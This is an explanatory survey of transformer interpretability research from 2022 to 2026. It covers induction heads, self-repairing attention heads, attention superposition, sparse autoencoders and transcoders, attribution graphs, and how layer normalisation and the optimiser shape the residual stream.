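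Singh and colleagues (2024) studied why induction heads appear so suddenly. They trained small transformers on synthetic data and held selected activations fixed throughout training, so they could study one part of the circuit while controlling another. They traced the sudden change to the interaction of three subcircuits. Such an interaction could plausibly cause an abrupt change, because matching the present token with copied tokens is useless until another head has copied them. They also found that a model forms several induction heads whose effects add up. Their setting is much simpler than language, so it can't show what else forms at the same time in a large model.

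Together with the original weight analysis, this makes a strong case that the mechanism exists in small transformers.

### Why one layer fails where two succeed

A one-layer head can't build the shifted keys it needs, but that doesn't rule out another method that uses many heads. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied this possibility in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a blank if there is no earlier copy. They proved that for a one-layer model with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits per number to do this, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to the text's length, n, so the model would have to be very large for long texts. A two-layer model can do the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and p only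 has to grow with the logarithm of n.

The proof uses a puzzle. Alice has a list of k bits, say 1, 0, 1, 1. Bob has a position in the list, say 3. Alice may send Bob a single message, and he must then name the bit at that position. She doesn't know which position he has, so her message needs at least k bits.

Alice and Bob can turn the puzzle into an induction task by putting one of Bob's symbols before each of Alice's bits. He uses a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before the others, and the text ends with another question mark:

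0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

A model that solves the task finds the earlier question mark and outputs the 1 after it, which is the third bit.

Now suppose the model has one layer. At the last position, a head adds up one term per token and divides by the sum of the unnormalised attention weights. Each term depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark, so Alice can add up the terms for her bits without knowing Bob's symbols. She sends him her totals for all the heads, in a message of roughly hmp bits, and he adds his own terms and finishes the calculation. Since Bob can't solve the puzzle from a message shorter than k bits, hmp must be at least proportional to k, which is about half of n.

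The argument fails with two layers because the first layer can combine each of Alice's bits with the symbol before it. Alice then can't compute her share of the second layer's sums on her own.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states the result carefully, as a limit on one-layer models whose size doesn't grow fast enough with the length of the text. It also shows how loosely people now use the term "induction head", which it applies to a whole transformer that performs the task.

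The theorem doesn't rule out a one-layer model of ordinary size solving the task on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the most that the models in "A Mathematical Framework" read. With 12 heads and 16 bits per number, Alice's message has room for 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288 bits, even counting only the 64 numbers in each value vector. The evidence that such models don't learn the task comes from training. Induction heads never formed in Anthropic's ordinary one-layer models, and Sanford and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Bietti and colleagues had difficulty training one-layer models on the task but succeeded with two layers.

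The product hmp also implies that heads and width are interchangeable, which isn't always true. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) counts heads as a separate resource and cites a proof that two narrow heads can solve tasks that a single head of any width can't.

Two layers also have limits. A richer induction head might look for an earlier place where the last k tokens all match. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves that an attention-only model with two layers of one head each can't represent such a head if k is 4 or more, even when the text has only two symbols. The proof depends on an extra assumption about the model, so it doesn't rule out every two-layer design.

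### Heads that copy words and meanings

Heads that fit the behavioural definition clearly occur in larger models, including all the multi-layer models Olsson and colleagues studied. The definition doesn't specify how a head finds the right token. In GPT-2, for instance, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of pointer arithmetic, the method from Exercise 2 that copies a position instead of a token's identity.

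Some of these heads also do more than literal copying, as Olah's demonstrations showed. A translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model scores 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens but only 0.20 for copying, so it attends to the right tokens without doing much to raise their logits. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output. Another head works on lines like those in Olah's made-up rule, but with four labels, one for each combination of categories. It gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type, compared with about 25% for a head that didn't distinguish between the four types, which appear in random order.

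Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that the heads that copy words are largely different from those that copy tokens. They studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, including Llama 2 and Llama 3.

Their test uses words such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". One prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a final "w". A second prompt ends the same way but has a different first half, so nothing in it suggests "ax". The researchers took a head's output just before the final "w" in the first prompt and inserted it at the same place in the second. If "ax" became more probable, the head carried information about more than the next token, "w". They repeated this with 1,024 names and phrases. To find ordinary token induction heads, they used random tokens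 instead of words and measured the effect on the next token.

The two rankings had little overlap. In "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", a token head about to copy the word attends to "window". A concept head, as Feucht and colleagues call the other kind, attends to "ane", where the model has seen the whole word. They then removed the top heads of each kind from Llama 2 and tested it on lists of words:

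| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Still works |
| Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Still works | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Still works | Still works |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them token by token or as whole words. On longer texts, with 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, and Llama 3 rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line.

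These results hold less clearly for Pythia, one of the four models, and the separation is weaker for single-token words. Whether concept heads deserve the name "induction head" is also debatable. Like induction heads, they find an earlier passage and carry forward what came next. But they attend to a different token, and the experiments don't show that they depend on a previous-token head. Some of the top concept heads in OLMo 2 behaved like token heads earlier in training, which suggests a connection, but Pythia showed no such clear pattern.

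### Which heads learn from examples?

"In-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues used it to mean how much the loss falls as a text gets longer. Most other researchers mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, tall:" gives a few examples of a task for the model to continue. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this difference and chose the first meaning because it covers more than a set of selected tasks. They assumed that the two measures are correlated.

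Few-shot learning may rely on another kind of head. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies heads whose combined output represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". When researchers add this function vector to a run without useful examples, the model performs the task. In GPT-J, induction heads were among the heads with the largest effect. Other influential heads attended to the example answers in the same way but showed no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

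Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer taught the task, and inserted the average output. They scored each head by how much inserting it raised the probability of the correct answer.

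In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both function vectors and induction. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. Yet heads at the top of one ranking were usually at about the 90th to 95th percentile of the other. This correlation complicates the ablation results. Like earlier researchers, Yin and Steinhardt found in their first experiment that removing induction heads harms few-shot learning, but some of the heads they removed also had high function-vector scores.

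They therefore repeated the ablations, but when removing one kind of head, they kept any that also scored in the top 2% for the other kind. On 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

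One could object that this procedure understates the importance of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had argued that the same heads do both literal copying and more abstract work, and the procedure may spare a head that does both because of its high function-vector score. This objection has some merit for ablations of up to 20% of all heads, but less for ablations of the top 2% in the seven models without overlap, where no heads were spared. The experiment is good evidence that large models can do these tasks without heads that mainly copy.

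The result was different on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference between early and late loss. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt describe the 2022 work as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers. This overlooks most of its 34 models, but they are right that its ablations covered only small ones. Their own results contradict the common belief that induction heads explain few-shot learning in large models, but are consistent with the narrower claim that induction heads help a model predict later tokens in a long text.

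Function-vector heads and concept heads also appear to do different things. Feucht and colleagues took concept-head outputs from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they inserted function-vector-head outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the second prompt's word into English. So concept heads carry the word and function-vector heads carry the choice of language. The division isn't perfect, since in each of the two Llama models the same head ranks first in both groups.

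Part of the remaining disagreement is about names. Feucht and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues that calls function-vector heads "symbolic induction heads" because the heads seem to apply induction to abstract variables. Under this broader definition, induction heads could explain few-shot learning, but the claim would no longer be about the circuit that Elhage and colleagues found.

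Induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning because they may help function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, at about the same time that few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and many of them had been induction heads earlier. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They suspect that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

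## 2022 to 2026: attention heads that share work, and the missing MLP layers

When researchers ablate an attention head to find out what it contributes, they also change the outputs of later heads that read from it. The effects of removing heads one at a time may therefore not add up to the effect of removing them together, even though the heads' outputs add exactly in the residual stream.

### Heads that compensate for one another

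The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small. In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of attention heads that ends with "name mover" heads, which attend to " Mary" and raise its logit. When they removed the name movers, other heads that had contributed little began to raise the logit of " Mary" instead. They called these heads backup name movers, and the general name for such compensation is self-repair.

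Suppose three heads affect the logit of " Mary", and a researcher removes head A. The numbers are invented:

| Head | Normal run | Without head A |
|---|---|---|
| A, a name mover | +3.0 | 0 |
| B, a backup in a later layer | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| C, a suppressing head in a later layer | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Total | +2.3 | +1.1 |

Head C resembles the head in *Copy Suppression*. It lowers the logits of names that the model is already predicting, so it has less to suppress once A is ablated. Direct logit attribution gives A an effect of 3 because it measures what A wrote, but the model loses only 1.2 when A is ablated. A small loss after an ablation therefore doesn't prove that the head was inactive.

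Kamath and colleagues measured compensation of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicted " Sally". The researchers chose the heads that contributed most to carrying information from the first " Sally" to the last token, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They edited the keys of these heads to remove the directions that represent the name of an aunt or uncle, and the model then predicted generic names for aunts instead. When they also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

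Their explanation is that when one head stops attending to " Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. Freezing the attention patterns prevents this. The measurement covers one prompt and captures only compensation that works through these patterns, but it shows that the effect can be large.

### One pattern spread over several heads

If heads can replace one another, a single head may not be the right unit to study. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed that models put attention patterns in superposition, using combinations of heads to represent more patterns than they have heads.

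Researchers trained small one-layer models on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. These skip-trigrams had the same source token but different endings, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". One head can't store several of them without errors like "keep in bay". When the skip-trigrams outnumbered the heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers concluded that studying a single head in isolation could be misleading.

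At that point they didn't know what algorithm the model used. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that two heads are enough for a large number of these skip-trigrams. One head always attends to the present token and predicts the ending that would be right after "keep". The other attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, it attends to the present token and writes the negative of the other head's prediction:

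| Text so far | Predicting head | Cancelling head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | +5 to " mind" | 0 | +5 to " mind" |
| "keep … at" | +5 to " bay" | 0 | +5 to " bay" |
| "in", without "keep" | +5 to " mind" | −5 to " mind" | 0 |
| "at", without "keep" | +5 to " bay" | −5 to " bay" | 0 |

This also solves the "keep in bay" problem, because the ending now comes from the OV column for " in" or " at" instead of the one for "keep".

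The task therefore needs only a copying head and a negative copying head, which is a serious objection to the original interpretation. The trained models divided the skip-trigrams between their heads less neatly than this, but they never had to fit more patterns than heads. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they were no longer certain "attention head superposition" was the best description. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model* has a similar weakness, since one head with enough dimensions can solve its task. When work seems to be spread over several heads, they may just be carrying out an algorithm that nobody has recognised yet.

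A later experiment avoids this objection by fixing the number of patterns in advance. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated data from five artificial heads and trained a model to imitate them with two. The model received all five attention patterns and learned to mix them into two, using the same mixture for the OV weights. The five patterns formed a regular geometric arrangement, much like features in earlier toy models of superposition. This happened when the OV circuits were sparse (most of their entries were zero) and tended not to when they were dense. The experiment shows that heads can hold patterns in superposition, but the model did not have to compute any attention patterns from text.

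*Gated Attention Blocks* tries to separate the work that attention heads share. It trains a modified attention block to reproduce the original block's outputs, with a penalty for using many heads at a time. On the skip-trigram data, this method assigns each pattern to a single modified head.

### Where path expansion stops

Even a complete account of attention heads would leave out most of a normal transformer. In a block with 768 dimensions, the query, key, value and output weights of all 12 heads total 4 × 768 × 768, or about 2.4 million. The MLP layer has two matrices of 768 × 3,072 entries, or about 4.7 million weights, which is two thirds of the block's total. Elhage and colleagues call leaving out MLP layers "a major weakness of our work". They add that without these layers one can probably understand even less than the remaining third, because many heads interact with them.

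Path expansion still works up to the point where an MLP layer applies GeLU. In a one-layer model with an MLP layer after the heads, the values that enter the neurons are

a_pre = Id ⊗ W_I W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_I W_OV^h W_E)

This is the formula for the one-layer model's logits with W_I in place of W_U. The column of W_I W_E for " dog" shows how much " dog" excites or inhibits each neuron when it is the current token. The column of W_I W_OV^h W_E for " dog" shows the same when head h attends to it. After GeLU the model is linear again, so W_U W_O gives each neuron's effect on the logits, where W_O is now the MLP layer's output matrix.

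GeLU is the obstacle because it keeps a neuron's output from being a sum of one part from each token. If a neuron receives 2 from " dog" through an attention head and −3 from " its" through the direct path, the sum is −1, which GeLU turns into about −0.16. Applying GeLU to the two parts separately gives 1.95 and about 0, which add up to 1.95. The brackets therefore can't be multiplied out any further. The softmax in attention causes less trouble because it only sets the weights A, which a researcher can record and reuse, whereas GeLU changes the information that travels along the path. The problem compounds in a deeper model because the next MLP layer reads the result and applies GeLU again.

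Elhage and colleagues suggested interpreting the neurons one at a time, as the Distill researchers had done for images. GeLU acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage features to line up with single neurons, and there are also four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. But Elhage's team could rarely form a hypothesis about what a neuron did. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. In his February 2023 summary, Olah cited strong evidence from Black and colleagues that typical neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. He was relieved that others were finding this too.

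### Three features in two dimensions

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" names superposition as a suspected cause. In superposition, a model represents more features than a vector has entries. Suppose a vector has only two entries but has to represent three features: French text, computer code and sport. The model can give each feature its own direction, at 120 degrees to the others: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for code and (−0.5, −0.87) for sport. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product with its direction and then applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero.

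| Features present | Vector | French, code and sport as read |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The model reads a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. Two features that occur together interfere and appear at half strength, and all three together cancel out. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, about 3% of texts contain exactly one and only about 0.03% contain more than one, so the model gains a third feature and rarely makes a mistake.

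The first entry rises for French and falls for both code and sport, so it has no single meaning, although each direction does. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, demonstrated this packing in small trained networks.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions that rarely occur together, researchers can try to recover the directions from a large sample of a model's internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network for this purpose. It works in four steps:

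1. Run the language model on a lot of text and record a vector x from the same place each time, such as the neurons of one MLP layer.
2. Compute f = ReLU(W_enc x + b). The vector f usually has far more entries than x, and each entry is a candidate feature.
3. Rebuild the original vector as x̂ = W_dec f. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction.
4. Train both matrices to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

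In the two-dimensional example, the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec could both be the three directions. The vector (−0.5, 0.87) would give f = (0, 1, 0), which W_dec turns back into (−0.5, 0.87). If French and code were both present, the autoencoder would return only half of the vector, and the rest would be error.

In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer. It was less clear whether the model itself used these features. Researchers have to choose how many features to extract, and there is no obvious right number. On artificial data with a known number of features, the Anthropic researchers found a measure that identified the correct number. In networks that classify handwritten digits, they hoped the error would stop falling sharply at some number of features, but they found no such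 point. They also had no clear evidence from language models that they had found the "true features", or all of them.

An autoencoder has another limit for anyone who wants to trace a computation. It describes a vector after the MLP layer has produced it, but not how the layer did so. A transcoder reads the vector that enters the MLP layer and predicts what the layer writes to the stream:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b), ŷ = W_dec f

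It replaces the whole MLP layer and uses interpretable features instead of neurons. The product W_enc W_OV^h W_E shows which attended tokens excite a feature, as W_I W_OV^h W_E did for a neuron. Templeton, Batson and colleagues at Anthropic described this as extending the linear analysis in "A Mathematical Framework".

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* tested the idea on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Its transcoders were at least as good as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, accuracy and interpretability. With transcoders, the influence of one feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the text, multiplied by a product of weights that is the same for every text.

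### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied this approach to an 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. If a^ℓ stands for the feature activations at layer ℓ, the prediction for that layer's MLP output is

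ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^ℓ′

The largest versions had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. Putting the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, the researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation, and add back the transcoder's errors. This local replacement model gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt, and only the features' activation functions remain non-linear.

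The researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the possible next tokens. The strength of an edge from feature s to feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_{s→t} adds up all the linear paths from s to t. Suppose a feature at " dog" has activation 2. One head carries it to " its" with an attention weight of 0.61, and multiplying its decoder direction by W_OV and the later feature's encoder direction gives 3. This path contributes 2 × 0.61 × 3 = 3.66 to the later feature.

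Much of this comes directly from the 2021 paper, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge:

| Method | Elhage and colleagues | Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention patterns | Make the logits linear in the tokens | Make each feature's input linear in earlier features |
| Linear paths | Run from tokens to logits | Run between tokens, features and logits |
| Virtual weights | Connect layers | Connect features |
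| QK circuits | Expanded into tokens and head outputs | Left out |

Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large virtual weight between them just because their directions overlap. If the two are never active in the same text, the weight has no effect. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that predicts the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

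Multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together on real text gave a more sensible list. But this correction can make a tiny weight look important if the features often occur together. Shlegeris's objection to interpreting weights without the data therefore also applies to this much larger model.

### How much the graphs explain

The full replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't show how often the two models agree on text in general. It also doesn't measure how much of the original's computation anyone understands.

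The local model's perfect match is even weaker evidence, because the correction for errors guarantees it. The errors appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there unexplained. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The researchers typically remove about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

What remains can still be informative. For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum, and these combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit, which fits the graph well. But when they suppressed the features for 9, it answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

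### Does the replacement work the same way?

The main objection to this method is that a replacement model can produce the right output through different steps from the original model. Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to this. Suppose a model has to name the currency used in Kyoto. One MLP layer reads "Kyoto" and writes "Japan", and the next reads "Japan" and writes "yen". A single cross-layer feature could read "Kyoto" and write "Japan" to the output of the first layer and "yen" to the output of the second. It would reproduce both layers perfectly, but the graph would show "Kyoto" leading straight to "yen". Training may favour this shortcut because it penalises active features, and the shortcut uses one instead of two.

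Ameisen and colleagues recognise that their replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original model, so they test each graph on the original. They change a feature's contribution and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the Kyoto example, replacing "Japan" with another country between the two layers would expose the shortcut, because the original's answer would change and the graph predicts that it wouldn't. Across their prompts, the results generally matched the graphs, with some deviations.

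This is a good reply for the edges they tested, but it doesn't validate a whole graph. They also held the attention patterns fixed during these tests, so a later head couldn't start attending to a new token, which is how heads seemed to compensate in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. The tests show how one part affects another without that kind of self-repair. The effect may be smaller when the patterns can change.

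Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since replicated and extended the work. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports a separate attempt. Replications make it less likely that the results depend on one company's models or software, but they don't show whether a transcoder follows the same steps as the original.

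### Explaining where heads attend

Freezing attention patterns leaves out why a head attends to a token. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the original graph shows only that information went from the first " Sally" to the prediction. It doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part of induction.

In July 2025 Kamath and colleagues filled much of this gap by expanding the attention scores, as "A Mathematical Framework" had done for two-layer models. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream vector at each position as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. Each score is then a sum of terms, one for each pair of these parts, and the researchers can rank the terms by size.

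In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to predict " Sue" after the second " Mary". The heads involved matched a feature for "Mary" in the query with a feature for "the token after 'Mary'" in the key, the same shifted key that the 2021 induction head uses. They also matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle in both the query and the key, so they combined literal induction with a search by meaning.

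The method also revealed how attention heads help Haiku check an object's colour, which the earlier graphs would have hidden. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did. The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for the matching heads and mostly negative for the others, so a version of the 2021 eigenvalue test was still useful in a commercial model.

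Kamath and colleagues put features at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer. This avoids the huge number of paths through successive heads. But they used autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear. They also explain only the scores before the softmax, and their method can't yet automatically pick out the important competitors for a head's attention.

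The same tools provided a better test of whether real models spread attention patterns over several heads. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, trained transcoders that move features between tokens in an 18-layer model. Each of the 100,000 features could use its own weighted combination of a layer's heads. Limiting every feature to one head made the features harder to interpret, and the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. In another test, an autoencoder that covered heads in layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders.

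Jermyn and colleagues call the single-head result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. That seems about right, because the comparison shows that useful patterns often involve several heads, but it doesn't show that there are more patterns than heads. Backup heads that do the same job could produce some of the same advantage. Olah also thinks attention heads can exhibit superposition, though probably not in quite the same way as neurons.

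Research on attention scores continued in 2026. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits a head's query and key space into interpretable features, then calculates how much each adds to the score and how much they leave unexplained. Anthropic's HeadVis, an open-source tool for examining single heads, combines attention patterns with feature attributions through both the QK and the OV circuit. It is designed to show heads on a broad range of text, because a head can behave quite differently there than on a specialised dataset. Olah had similarly criticised Wang and colleagues' analysis of the GPT-2 name circuit for using only a narrow set of sentences.

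## 2023 to 2026: normalisation, preferred axes and newer architectures

In the idealised model, each layer reads the residual stream through a matrix and adds its output to the stream, and no coordinate of the stream is special. But trained transformers rescale the stream vector before each layer reads it, and a few of the stream's coordinates are far larger than the rest. Many newer models also change the attention formula or replace the single running sum that forms the stream.

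### What folds into the weights

For a stream vector x with d entries, layer normalisation computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the average of the entries and σ is their standard deviation. The vectors γ (the gain) and β (the bias) come from training, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

Subtracting the average is a matrix multiplication. The matrix is Z = Id − J/d, where every entry of J is 1. In two dimensions Z has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and it turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). The gain is multiplication by a diagonal matrix Γ. A layer that reads with W_I therefore receives

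W_I LN(x) = (1/σ)(W_I Γ Z) x + W_I β

A program can compute W_I Γ Z and W_I β once and use them as the layer's weights and bias. Only the division by σ remains, because σ depends on x. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which omits μ and β but has the same problem, because it divides by the root mean square of x's entries.

Suppose a model with a two-dimensional stream applies RMSNorm before the unembedding. One head writes (1, 0). The row of W_U for " tail" is (3, 0), and the row for " own" is zero. A second head writes only to the second coordinate:

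| Second head's output | Stream | Root mean square | Logit of " tail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 4.24 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 7) | (1, 7) | 5 | 0.6 |

W_U doesn't read the second coordinate, so without normalisation the second head would have no effect. With normalisation, the second head cuts the first head's contribution from 4.24 to 0.6.

Elhage and colleagues describe the division as a variable reweighting of the paths through it. All paths through the same normalisation share one factor, so a reader can still compare them. They warn that paths through different layers get different factors, which makes virtual heads built from different layers hard to compare. They also suggest training models with batch normalisation, which uses fixed averages after training and so folds completely into the weights. But it works less well in language models.

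### Taking the division out of GPT-2

In GPT-2, σ varies little between tokens, except at the first position and at the token that marks the end of a text, so one could try replacing it with a fixed number. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) found that doing this everywhere at once breaks GPT-2 small beyond repair. He then replaced one normalisation at a time and trained the model a little further after each step. This took about 500 million tokens, or two hours on one processor.

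The final model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that kept its normalisation and had similar extra training. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimated that reducing a model from 117 million parameters to 93 million would raise its loss by about 0.05.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, also removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty that keeps σ similar across positions. On web text the loss was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than with normalisation, and longer training did not close the gap. On the Pile, the largest model had a median loss of about 1.1 but an average of 130, because it failed badly on a few sequences.

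Removing normalisation made direct logit attribution exact. The method normally keeps σ at its recorded value. In the example above, it gives the second head an effect of 0 on " tail", but subtracting that head's output (0, 7) before the normalisation changes the logit by 3.64. Baroni and colleagues compared the two calculations for every head in GPT-2 small. The results differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect in the original model and by 0% in the model without normalisation. The method still measures only a head's direct effect, so erasure and self-repair remain a problem. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal vector, did not improve, so its errors probably come from other non-linear steps.

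The small rise in loss does not establish both papers' conclusion that layer normalisation does little in a trained model, because a model can learn to do without something it used before. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but change all the logits about equally. They affect the probabilities mainly by raising σ, which shrinks the differences between logits, much as the second head did in the example. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three of these neurons at their average values, loss rose in the original GPT-2 Medium but did not change in the version without normalisation. That version was also overconfident. A model without normalisation is therefore only an approximate guide to the original, though it is useful to study in its own right.

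### Why no coordinate should be special

Suppose we rotate every stream vector with the same matrix R. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so RᵀR = Id. To compensate, we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ on the right. A layer then computes

(W_I Rᵀ)(R x) = W_I x

as it did before. For example, the row (2, 1) gives 7 when it reads (3, 1). A quarter turn changes them to (−1, 2) and (−1, 3), and the dot product is still 1 + 6 = 7.

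Every rotation of the residual stream gives a different set of weights for the same function, so the architecture gives no reason for a single coordinate to have a meaning. Standard layer normalisation is a small exception, because it subtracts an average over the coordinates and has a separate gain for each one. RMSNorm with a single gain avoids this, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

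### What training does to the coordinates

Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 dimensions had values above 6 or below −6 somewhere in the test text. If the axes were arbitrary, each feature would be spread over all the coordinates, with about 1/36 (1/√1280) of its size in each.

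The researchers measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The entries of a vector in a random direction follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with a single entry of 20 and 1,279 entries of 1 or −1, in about equal numbers, has a kurtosis of about 73. The trained model's vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, but after a random rotation it fell to almost exactly 3.

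Layer normalisation was the first proposed cause of the large coordinates, but a model with RMSNorm and a single gain had them too, which rules it out. Another proposed cause was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add large numbers to small ones, so it might help to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating all the weights of the trained RMSNorm model hardly changed its loss, which is evidence against this explanation.

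Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. All layers shared one rotation in the first model, while every read and write had its own in the second. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, and the stream had a kurtosis of about 3 in both. With the shared rotation, however, large coordinates reappeared in the axes that the layers used for their own computation. They nearly vanished with independent rotations, so they seem to arise only when the weights of many layers use the same axes.

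This points to Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the weights. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so on the first step every weight moves by about the same amount. Leaving aside the sign and the step size, a gradient of (1, 0.1) produces the update (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78) and the update is again (1, 1), but that is (1.41, 0) in the old axes. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both cases.

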